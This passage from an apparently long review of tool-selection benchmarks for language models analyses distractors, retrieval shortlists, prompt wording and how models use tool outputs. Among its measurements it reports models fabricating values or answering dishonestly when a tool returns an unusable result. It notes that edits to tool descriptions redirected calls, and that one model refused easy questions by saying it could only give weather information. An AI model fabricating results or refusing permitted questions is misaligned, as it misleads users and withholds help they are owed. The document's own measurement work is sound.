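Another likely explanation is that the software cut off every prompt at 8,192 tokens, so the models never saw many of the tools, sometimes including the target. For catalogues of 100 tools or more, the average prompt was 8,192 tokens for two of the collections and 8,184 for Glaive, however many tools the catalogue held. Judging by the smaller catalogues, a Glaive tool takes up about 130 tokens, so 100 of them would need about 13,000 tokens and 3,000 would need nearly 400,000.

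Cut-off prompts would also explain where the scores drop. BFCL's schemas are longer, at about 180 tokens each, so 50 of them would exceed the limit, and the BFCL pass rate collapses between 40 and 50 tools. The other two collapse between 50 and 100. Glaive's pass rate then stays roughly level up to 3,000 tools, as expected if the extra tools never reached the model. If the prompts were cut off, the benchmark is good evidence that a catalogue has to fit in the prompt, but weak evidence about how well small models choose among hundreds of tools that do fit.

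Garimella and colleagues also let the models make up to 15 attempts, with no feedback except "No". The average pass rate rose from 43.8% to 58.6%, but F1 rose only from 0.511 to 0.540. The smaller rise in F1 makes sense, because a model could stop as soon as its call passed the three stages, even if the tool was not the target. On BFCL items, the share of calls that named an existing tool rose from 66% to 99%. Raising the limit from 5 attempts to 15 added only about one percentage point to the pass rate but more than doubled the number of tokens.

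### Random and confusable distractors

Random distractors are often easy to rule out. A model that needs a password generator is unlikely to pick a tool that finds cinemas. Real catalogues tend to contain groups of similar tools, so a test with random distractors may overstate how well a model would choose from a real catalogue.

In *TOOLMATH*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied this similarity deliberately. They turned the steps of written solutions to competition mathematics problems into about 12,000 tools, each a short Python program. The model sees each tool's name, description and arguments, but not its code. For every problem, the researchers can offer only the right tools, add distractors, or remove the right tools and leave only distractors. The distractors come in five levels of similarity, from tools for other branches of mathematics to tools that share keywords with the right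 ones.

They tested three older or smaller models at all five levels. The table shows the share of problems that a model solved with only the right tools and still solved after the researchers added distractors:

| Distractors added | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From other branches of mathematics | 90.0% | 66.1% | 94.3% |
| Random | 89.6% | 67.7% | 94.8% |
| Random, from the same branch | 89.4% | 66.8% | 90.3% |
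| Most similar descriptions | 90.8% | 77.2% | 89.6% |
| Most shared keywords | 89.6% | 73.0% | 86.9% |

Only Qwen2.5-7B clearly got worse as the distractors became more similar to the correct tool. GPT-4o mini barely changed, and Llama 3 8B did better with similar distractors than with unrelated ones, perhaps because a similar tool can sometimes do the same job.

These percentages can also make distractors look more harmful than they are. A model that answers inconsistently will fail some problems on a second run that it solved on the first, even if nothing has changed, and the paper has no such repeat run for comparison. With five distractors from the same branch, Qwen2.5-7B's overall accuracy rose slightly, from 59.6% to 60.6%, so it must have solved at least as many new problems as it stopped solving.

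ToolMATH scores the final answer, so a model can pick a poor tool, detect the odd result and still solve the problem. It is therefore a weak test of whether similar distractors cause wrong choices. GEAR's trouble with Multilingual QA is more direct evidence that they do. So is the experiment by Faghih and colleagues, in which small edits to a tool's description redirected most of the calls.

For frontier models, Choi and colleagues report results only with five random distractors from the same branch. Each cell gives the accuracy, followed by the share of problems on which the model called any tool:

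| Model | Right tools only | Distractors added | Right tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | 98.4%, 66% | 97.8%, 68% | 97.8%, 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.2%, 5% | 99.0%, 19% | 98.9%, 18% |
| GPT-5 | 99.2%, 4% | 99.2%, 5% | 99.0%, 0.3% |

Removing the right tools hardly affected accuracy because these models can solve the problems unaided, so the call rates are more informative. Claude used tools on about two-thirds of the problems when the right tools were available but on only 15% when they were missing, so it usually detected that nothing in the catalogue fitted. Llama 3 8B, by contrast, called a tool on 93% of the problems even when only distractors were available, and it solved 9% of those.

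### Searching a catalogue before choosing

When software searches a large catalogue and passes the model a shortlist, the search may miss the target tool or the model may choose another tool from the list. The overall accuracy is the product of two rates:

accuracy = (share of shortlists that contain the target) × (share of those on which the model chooses it)

In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) measured both rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They combined 370 BFCL functions into one catalogue and ranked them for each of 120 requests with BM25, a word-matching formula that was also one of GEAR's baselines. They compared three ways of making a shortlist from this ranking. One always included only the top tool, another always included the top five, and the third used a small trained program to decide how many to include. Claude had to pick exactly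 one tool from the shortlist.

| Shortlist | Target not on the list | Target on the list, Claude chose another tool | Claude chose the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tool only | 35.0% | 0% | 65.0% |
| Variable, 2.2 tools on average | 23.1% | 5.2% | 71.7% |
| Top five tools | 15.8% | 10.9% | 73.3% |

In every row, the search caused more failures than the model did. With five tools, a model that always chose correctly would have scored 84.2%, so replacing Claude with a better model could add at most 11 points unless the search also improved. Some of Claude's errors may not be real, because the combined catalogue contains near-duplicates such as `calc_area_triangle` and `calculate_triangle_area`, and the answer key accepts only one.

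Repantis and colleagues conclude that shorter lists help the model choose. When the target tool was on the list, Claude picked it 93.1% of the time with the variable-length list and 87.1% of the time with five tools. But these rates cover different requests, because the shorter lists more often left out targets that the search had ranked low, and requests with low-ranked targets are probably harder.

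A shorter list saves tokens, but the variable list lowered accuracy on the 23 requests for which the search ranked the target second to fifth. When the variable list contained the target, Claude chose correctly 76.8% of the time, compared with 60.9% for the list of five. But the variable list contained the target for only 62.3% of these requests, so Claude found the right tool for about 48% of all 23, compared with 61% with five tools. Across all 120 requests, the two methods' totals differed by only two requests.

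### A different correction for chance

To judge how long the shortlist should be, Repantis and colleagues use a score called "bits over random", which Repantis and others introduced in an earlier paper. If a catalogue has *N* tools and one of them is correct, a random shortlist of *K* tools contains it with probability *K*/*N*. The score compares the search with that baseline:

bits over random = log₂ [(share of shortlists that contain the target) / (*K*/*N*)]

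Each additional bit doubles the factor by which the search beats chance. In the Claude experiment, the top tool was the target for 65.0% of requests, about 240 times the chance rate of 1/370, which gives 7.9 bits. The top five tools included the target for 84.2% of requests, about 62 times the chance rate of 5/370, which gives 6.0 bits. The score is therefore higher when the search returns one tool, although Claude chose the right tool more often when it saw five. The developer still has to decide how much a missed tool matters.

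Bits over random differs from the simple formula used for GEAR in two ways. It measures only whether the target reached the shortlist, while the simple formula measures whether the final choice was correct. It also has no fixed maximum, because a perfect search scores log₂(*N*/*K*), which rises with the size of the catalogue. The two scores can move in opposite directions. If we treat GEAR's choice as a shortlist of one, its score on arithmetic rises from 1.8 bits with four tools to 2.9 bits with ten, while the simple corrected score falls from 0.80 to 0.71. With ten tools, GEAR beat chance by a larger factor but chose the wrong tool more often.

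Repantis and colleagues used the score to train the program that sets the length of the list. The program goes down the ranking one tool at a time, deciding at each whether to stop. If the list contains the target when it stops, the program earns a reward of log₂(*N*/*K*), which is larger for shorter lists. In a separate run on the 370 functions, its lists included the target for 90.3% of requests and averaged 7.4 tools. A fixed list of 50 tools included the target for 90.8%.

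The program depends on a reasonable ranking, though. MetaTool's tool names and descriptions share few words with the requests, and when BM25 ranked the tools, the program showed 81 of 100 candidates on average. A search based on meaning cut that average to about two, but the share of requests whose list contained the target fell from 96% to 73%.

### When similar tools don't work

Searching by meaning can return a tool that sounds right but can't do the job, such as a flight tracker when the user wants to book a flight. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Relevance to Validity*, studied this problem in 29,178 tasks whose 20 most similar tools included at least one that would work and one that wouldn't. For 44.25% of the tasks, a working and a non-working tool had similarity scores less than 0.01 apart.

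That figure is less serious than it sounds, because twenty tools can form up to 100 pairs of a working and a non-working tool. With that many pairs, one near-tie is likely even if the search ranks most of the tools well, and the tie may be far down the list. But the figure does mean that a similarity score alone often can't separate a working tool from a non-working one.

To remedy this, Dong and colleagues' system checks whether a tool's functions support the operation and arguments that the task needs, and whether the tool suits the user's circumstances, such as platform or location. In 408 pairs of tasks that differed in one such circumstance, the change made a suitable tool unsuitable in 62 cases. They grade rankings with NDCG@5, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for suitable tools near the top of the first five. On ordinary lists, the system scored 0.873, compared with 0.841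 for the best rival. On lists built around changed circumstances, the gap was much larger, 0.624 against 0.518.

A search can also fail because one message contains several tasks. *MagicSelector* (HONOR Agentic Search Team, 2026) describes a system for phone assistants that splits a message into separate tasks before it searches. The system then ends the shortlist of tools where the relevance scores drop sharply or the tools start to differ in meaning. The team mostly avoids letting the model look up tools itself while it works, because each lookup adds delay.

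Scores for frontier models on very large catalogues often combine failures to find the right tool with failures to choose it once found, as in Dai and colleagues' exact-match scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Unless developers know what share of the target tools each model found before choosing, they can't tell whether to improve the search or change the model.

### Five wordings of the same question

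Rewording the prompt can also change a score, even when the catalogue stays the same. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gave six open models the same questions in five wordings and recorded how often each model called a tool. For one question, the models had to give the number of heavy atoms in a molecule, which a tool can count. Qwen3-8B called the tool under four of the wordings and answered correctly each time. Under the fifth, which showed the molecule before the question, it tried to count the atoms itself, ran out of space and got the answer wrong.

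The study measures whether a model calls a tool, not which tool it picks. But if a test counts a missing call as an error, a model's tool-grounding accuracy can't exceed its call rate, the share of requests on which it calls a tool. On the molecule questions, Qwen3-8B's call rate varied by 43 points between wordings. Even if it picked the right tool on every call, its tool-grounding accuracy on such a test would vary by the same amount.

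Such changes in wording can reverse a comparison between two models. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how far the gap between each pair of models moved across the five wordings. On the molecule questions with tools, the median was 17 points, which is how far the gap moves if model A leads by 5 points under one wording and trails by 12 under another. The median was 2 points when the researchers put the tool's response in the prompt, so that no model had to call anything. With tools, 4 of the 15 pairs clearly changed order on the molecule questions, compared with none when the models reasoned without tools.

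Relying on one wording did less harm in practice than this suggests. Picking the best model under one wording and using it under the other four lowered accuracy by about 3 points on music questions and less than 1 point elsewhere. The top model usually stayed near the top, even when weaker models changed rank.

Part of the cause was an instruction to give only the answer, which led some models not to call a tool. Under that wording, Qwen2.5-72B called a tool on at most 3% of questions, compared with at least 61% under the other wordings. When the researchers removed the instruction, the model called tools under every wording. Removing it made little difference for Qwen3-8B and Phi-4. No single wording was the worst for all six models.

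The format of the calls also affects how often models use tools. In the main experiment, the models wrote calls as lines of plain text. When three of them used their built-in tool-calling format instead, they called a tool on nearly every molecule question, whatever the wording. But on mathematics problems, where the tools return only intermediate values, Qwen3-8B's call rate still ranged from 24% to 84% depending on the wording.

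Rewording may affect the choice of tool less than the decision to call one. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski cite a 2025 study by Ella Rabinovich and Ateret Anaby-Tavor in which calls matched the reference less often when requests were rephrased, and much of the drop came from the argument values. A tester can check this by running the same requests in several wordings and reporting the call rate and tool-grounding accuracy for each. Five wordings may be too few to show the full range. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used ten on the molecule questions, the gaps between models typically moved almost three times as far.

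Larger models may be less sensitive to wording. Among the Qwen3 models, the two smallest called tools more or less often depending on the wording, while those with 14 billion parameters or more called a tool under almost every wording. But the older Qwen2.5-72B varied the most of all the models, despite its size. The study included no frontier models, so its figures don't estimate how much those models' scores would change, but they are a reason to test them with several wordings.

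## Whether the right tool leads to the right answer

People who want high tool-grounding accuracy usually want correct answers, but a model can pick the right tool and still get the answer wrong. Lu and colleagues measured both for GEAR. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, GEAR chose the calculator 83.0% of the time, but when GPT-J wrote the calls, only 3.8% of the final answers were right. GPT-J did better without any tool, answering 5.6% correctly after seeing a few worked examples.

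| Requests | GEAR chose the target tool | GPT-J, examples and no tool | GPT-J with GEAR | GPT-3, examples and no tool | GPT-3 with GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.0% | 5.6% | 3.8% | 69.9% | 71.1% |
| All arithmetic | 85.0% | 13.4% | 15.2% | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Open questions | 61.0% | 31.9% | 38.6% | 54.9% | 46.6% |
| Commonsense questions | 64.7% | 30.0% | 38.6% | 58.0% | 55.4% |

GSM8K was an unusually bad case for GPT-J, which on average did better with GEAR on all three types of request. GPT-3 gained about two points on arithmetic but lost eight on open questions. GEAR chooses the tool before either large model receives the request, so the difference between their answers arises after that choice.

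### Why a correct choice can end in a wrong answer

On GSM8K, the main problem was the arguments passed to the calculator. GEAR returns the calculator's output as its final answer, and the calculator doesn't make arithmetic mistakes, so a wrong answer after choosing the calculator almost certainly comes from a wrong formula. For the problem about Janet's ducks, the model has to write (16 − 3 − 4) × 2. If it writes 16 − 3 − 4, the calculator correctly returns 9, which is the number of eggs she sells, not the $18 she earns. Replacing GPT-J with GPT-3 while keeping the same tool selection method raised the share of correct answers from 3.8% to 71.1%.

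Sometimes the right tool is too weak for the task. In GEAR's chatbot trial, most queries went to the right tool, but users were satisfied with only 50.5% of the machine translations. Lu and colleagues suspect that Google Translate couldn't handle the complex sentences that many users gave it.

A capable model may also not need the tool. GEAR's question-answering tool, ChatGPT, had far more knowledge than GPT-J but could add less to what GPT-3 already had. Tools also affect newer models differently. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) reports that access to tools raised one model's accuracy in mathematics by 10.47 points and another's by 3.96, but lowered that of a third, Qwen3-30B, by 4.13. The paper suggests that Qwen3-30B used tool calls in place of reasoning it needed for harder problems.

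Having a tool available can even make a model miss a question it would otherwise get right, although it correctly decides not to use the tool. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 500 easy questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. The models answered 98.2% correctly without tools, but 63.5% when offered a related tool that couldn't answer the question.

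Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy fell from 99.4% without tools to 23.4% with a tool available, although it called the tool only 7.8% of the time. It could identify an anemometer without tools, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. A test that only penalized needless calls would score this model at about 92%. The effect varied widely across models, and Grok 4.1 Fast answered every question correctly with the tool available. Adding one sentence to the prompt about the tool's scope raised Flash-Lite's accuracy to 64.4%.

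A model can also get the right answer from the "wrong" tool. On the WebQS questions, the version of ART that matches texts by meaning chose Wikipedia search only 1.1% of the time, but it still answered 17.7% of them correctly. GEAR chose search for more than half of these questions and answered 23.6% correctly. On TriviaQA, ART chose search 98.1% of the time and GEAR at most 63.0%, yet GEAR answered slightly more questions correctly (62.5% against 61.0%). ChatGPT can answer many trivia questions as well as a search can, so choosing ChatGPT instead of search often did no harm.

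### ToolFailBench

In GEAR, no model has to read the tool response and write an answer from it. Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, examines this step with 1,000 requests in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. A tool is necessary for 750 of them, and the model should answer the other 250 directly. Each field has nine tools, and each request goes through up to three steps:

1. The model reads the request and the schemas, and decides whether to call a tool.
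2. If it makes a valid call, the program returns a mock value that contradicts what the model probably remembers. For example, a tool might return a share price of $247.83 when the training data suggest about $180.
3. The model writes its final answer and can't make any more calls.

Because the tool's price contradicts the one the model remembers, the answer shows which of the two the model used. If the tool had returned $180, a model could have ignored it and given the same price from memory.

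The test sorts the responses into these outcomes:

| Outcome | Type of request | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Clean use | needs a tool | called the expected tool and reported what it returned |
| Skipped tool | needs a tool | made no valid call |
| Ignored result | needs a tool | called the tool, but gave an answer that doesn't reflect the response |
| Invented content | needs a tool | added figures, dates or similar details that the tool didn't return |
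| Needless call | needs no tool | called a tool anyway |
| Wrong direct answer | needs no tool | made no call, but answered incorrectly |
| Correct direct answer | needs no tool | made no call and answered correctly |

A fixed rule and two judge models each label every response, and the majority decides. The rule checks whether a call took place and whether the answer contains the returned value. It can fail a correct answer that words the value differently, and the judges are meant to catch these errors. One judge, Qwen3.5-397B, follows a decision tree, while the other, GLM-4.7, has to find evidence in the record for its label. The judges overruled the rule in 8.4% of cases. When all three disagreed, in 1.5% of cases, the rule's label stood. Using all three raised the average rate of clean use from 71.05% to 75.02%.

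Soni reports results for 19 models, but not for the largest ones from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The last column below, calculated from the published rates, gives the share of clean use among requests where the model did not skip the tool.

| Model | Clean use | Skipped tool | Ignored result | Invented content | Needless calls | Clean use when not skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.33% | 11.80% | 1.74% | 0.13% | 0.81% | 97.9% |
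| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.28% | 15.64% | 4.41% | 0.67% | 0% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.14% | 14.17% | 5.48% | 1.20% | 0% | 92.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.00% | 18.57% | 2.02% | 0.40% | 0% | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.58% | 24.23% | 11.17% | 2.02% | 77.73% | 82.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.32% | 20.64% | 30.43% | 1.61% | 98.39% | 59.6% |

Grok-4.3 had the highest rate of clean use, though its lead over Grok 4.1 Fast (84.11%) could be chance. On the requests that needed a tool, skipping it was the most common failure for 18 of the 19 models. When they didn't skip the tool, all the models except the two Llama models used the result cleanly more than 91% of the time. The right choice therefore usually led to the right answer, but the task was simple, since the model mostly had to repeat a value the tool returned. GSM8K is much harder because the model has to turn a story into a formula.

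Llama-3.1-8B was the exception, because its most common failure when a request needed a tool was ignoring the tool's result. It skipped the tool about as often as Qwen2.5-72B did (20.6% against 18.6%), but its rate of clean use was 32 percentage points lower. A test that checked only the tool call would have missed most of the difference between the two models.

The label "skipped" is slightly misleading, because the decision-tree judge also applies it when a model calls the wrong tool. Llama-3.1-8B was labeled as skipping the tool on a fifth of the requests that needed one, yet it called a tool on 98% of the requests that needed none. Many of its "skips" were therefore probably calls to the wrong tool or calls in an invalid format. The published results don't separate these cases, so they don't include a tool-grounding accuracy.

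Llama-3.1-70B called a tool on 77.73% of the requests that needed none, while Qwen2.5-72B, a model of about the same size, never did. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the needless calls. The test counts every needless call as a failure, even if the model then answers correctly, so these figures don't show how often the calls led to wrong answers.

Models ignored results more often in some fields than in others. Excluding the two Llama models, the median rate by the rule alone was 12.24% in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that models have plausible share prices in memory that compete with the returned ones, but the mock values may also have been easier to recognize in some fields.

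### Should a model believe a surprising result?

ToolFailBench marks a model as failing when it replaces the tool's value with its own, but a model could be right to doubt a tool. If a calculator returns 44,100 for 18% of 2,450, the user is better off with a model that notices the mistake. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *BENCH2ROBUST* that real tools can return outdated, partial or wrong data in a response that looks valid.

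Soni's prompts partly address this objection. Under the finance prompt, the model must treat the tool's value as the truth, because the model's training data are out of date. It may say that the value looks odd, but only after reporting it. If the model gives the remembered price instead, it violates the prompt and the user doesn't see the disagreement. The rule is sensible for share prices, since a difference from an old price is no sign that the tool has failed.

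But the rule also means that a model could do well by repeating whatever a tool returns. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) tests this danger by replacing tool responses with plausible but false ones. In one example, the tool attaches the highest revenue to the wrong store. The original table stays unchanged, so the model can check the tool's answer against it.

On 118 tasks, false responses lowered the success rate of GPT-based agents by 26 to 39 points, depending on the software that ran them. In one set-up, GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on numerical tasks fell from 100% to 32%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 100% to 68%. When given a false response, GPT-5.4-mini adopted it 79% of the time without checking it or mentioning a problem. It ignored only 5.5% of the results in ToolFailBench. The prompts and tasks differ, but a tendency to trust tools would help a model on Soni's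 test and hurt it on Tao and Yin's.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Sun and others (not the When2Tool team) gave models a deliberately faulty calculator. The models often accepted its wrong results, but they detected more of them when a short disclaimer in the prompt warned them.

Developers can also make their tools report failures clearly. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, models never made up a value when the tool reported an error, but they gave dishonest answers in up to 45.3% of cases when the tool returned an unusable value and marked the call as successful.

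A fairer test of judgment would mix surprising but true values with false ones and give the model a way to check them. A model that accepted every value would then fail on the false ones, and a model that relied on its memory would wrongly reject the true ones.

### Finding where a failure began

ToolFailBench gives each response a single label, although a bad argument may really be the result of a wrong choice of tool. Zheng and colleagues built ToolRobustBench to tell such cases apart. They wrote 40 simulated tools with fixed responses and used 16 of them in the main tests. They then disrupted one part of the process at a time and measured how often seven models completed the task:

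| What the researchers changed | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.9% |
| The tools' names and descriptions | 91.8% |
| The user's request | 77.3% |
| The running of the tool, for example with a timeout | 68.8% |
| The content of the tool response | 45.5% |

The models did much better with confusing tool descriptions than with damaged responses, but some of the damaged responses may no longer have contained the answer. The hardest ones had information missing. A person checked 60 of these and could recover at least part of the answer from 41.

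When a model failed, a program used fixed rules to trace the visible error to its source. Among failures with altered tool names or descriptions, the visible error differed from the source in 35.2% of cases. Among failures with damaged tool responses, the two differed in only 0.3%, because the model had usually made the right call and then misread the response.

To check these diagnoses, Zheng and colleagues took 98 failures and asked whether correcting the step that the program had blamed would have rescued the task:

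| Kind of failure | Number | Rescued |
|---|---|---|
| A single error | 48 | 48 |
| An early error followed by later ones | 28 | 23 |
| Several independent errors | 22 | 0 |

Overall, the correction would have rescued 71 of the 98 cases. The results in the top and bottom rows are nearly true by definition, because fixing the only error should be enough and fixing one of several shouldn't. The middle row is the real test of the method, which found the source in 23 of 28 cases there. This is good evidence that the diagnoses are useful, though the sample is small.

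The researchers also tried two practical fixes on GPT-5.4-mini, with 30 tasks each. One fix, for tasks with altered tool names, added a clearer alias beside each name, and successes rose from 21 to 30. The aliases partly restored the information they had removed, so some improvement was likely.

The other fix was for tasks with confusing requests. Many failures on these tasks looked like argument errors, but the program had traced them to the choice of tool. Telling the model to reason carefully about the arguments left the number of successes at 21. A developer who had looked only at the visible errors might have wasted time on this fix.

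### From choice to answer in numbers

Suppose a model chooses the right tool for 95% of requests. When the tool is right, it gets the arguments right 90% of the time, and when the whole call is right, it uses the response correctly 95% of the time. The share of requests on which every step goes right is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.81

The model picks the wrong tool for only 5% of requests, but 19% go wrong somewhere. Always choosing the right tool would raise the success rate from 81% to about 86%, while always getting the arguments right would raise it to about 90%. A developer would therefore gain roughly twice as much by working on the arguments as by working on tool choice.

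The losses grow quickly on longer tasks. With three such calls in a row, the chance that all three go right is about 54%. *Less Is More* (2026) uses the same reasoning to explain why an agent with tools matched the expected result on only 25.0% of its tasks, compared with 58.3% for another method. The agent took 4.8 steps on average, and even 90% accuracy at each step would mean only about 59% success. *Less Is More* did not test this explanation separately, and it also reports the agent getting a correct result from a tool and then misinterpreting it in the final answer.

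Multiplying the rates is exact in the example because each rate covers only requests on which the earlier steps went right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) shows that the product is exact even if the steps affect one another. But testers often measure each step separately, over all requests. The product is then guaranteed to be right only if the steps are independent, meaning that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another.

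If the three rates in the example came from separate tests, the true success rate could be anywhere from 80% to 90%. It would be 80% if the errors all fell on different requests, because the failures would add up to 5 + 10 + 5 = 20%. It would be 90% if the same difficult requests caused all the errors, because the 10% with bad arguments would include all the other failures.

Errors often occur together. A vague request can make it harder both to choose a tool and to fill in its arguments. In Choi and colleagues' mathematics test, Llama 3 8B's errors in choosing tools were strongly linked with nearly all its other errors when the catalogue contained only distractors.

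On longer tasks, one mistake can also make the next more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of repeated runs in which a call that departed from the usual path was associated with a 22.7-point rise in departures on the next call. Models can also recover from mistakes, which raises success above the product. But a retry doesn't always produce the right answer. The calls made by RFCD's small models became valid much faster than they became correct.

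ToolRobustBench allows a rough check on independence because Zheng and colleagues also combined pairs of disruptions. At medium strength, the models succeeded 62% of the time on average with the more harmful disruption of each pair alone, and about 89% with the other. If the effects were independent, multiplying these rates would predict about 55% success with both disruptions together, but the models succeeded 45% of the time. At the highest strength, the same calculation predicted about 21%, and the result was 20%.

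Testers also need enough requests that reach each step. *ToolWeaver* (2026) sorts failed runs by their first error. Bad arguments caused 10% to 20% of failures in simpler tasks, but only 4.9% in the hardest group. The share fell because the model chose the wrong tool so often that few runs got far enough to fail on arguments, not because it had become better at them.

A model can make a mistake and still answer correctly, as ART did on WebQS, so even an exact product can differ from the share of correct answers. If the model in the example answered half of the remaining 19% correctly, about 91% of its answers would be right. To measure how many correct answers are lost at each step, a tester could run the same requests three times and compare each run's number of correct answers with the previous run's. The model would work alone in the first run, receive the correct tool in the second and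 receive the complete correct call in the third.
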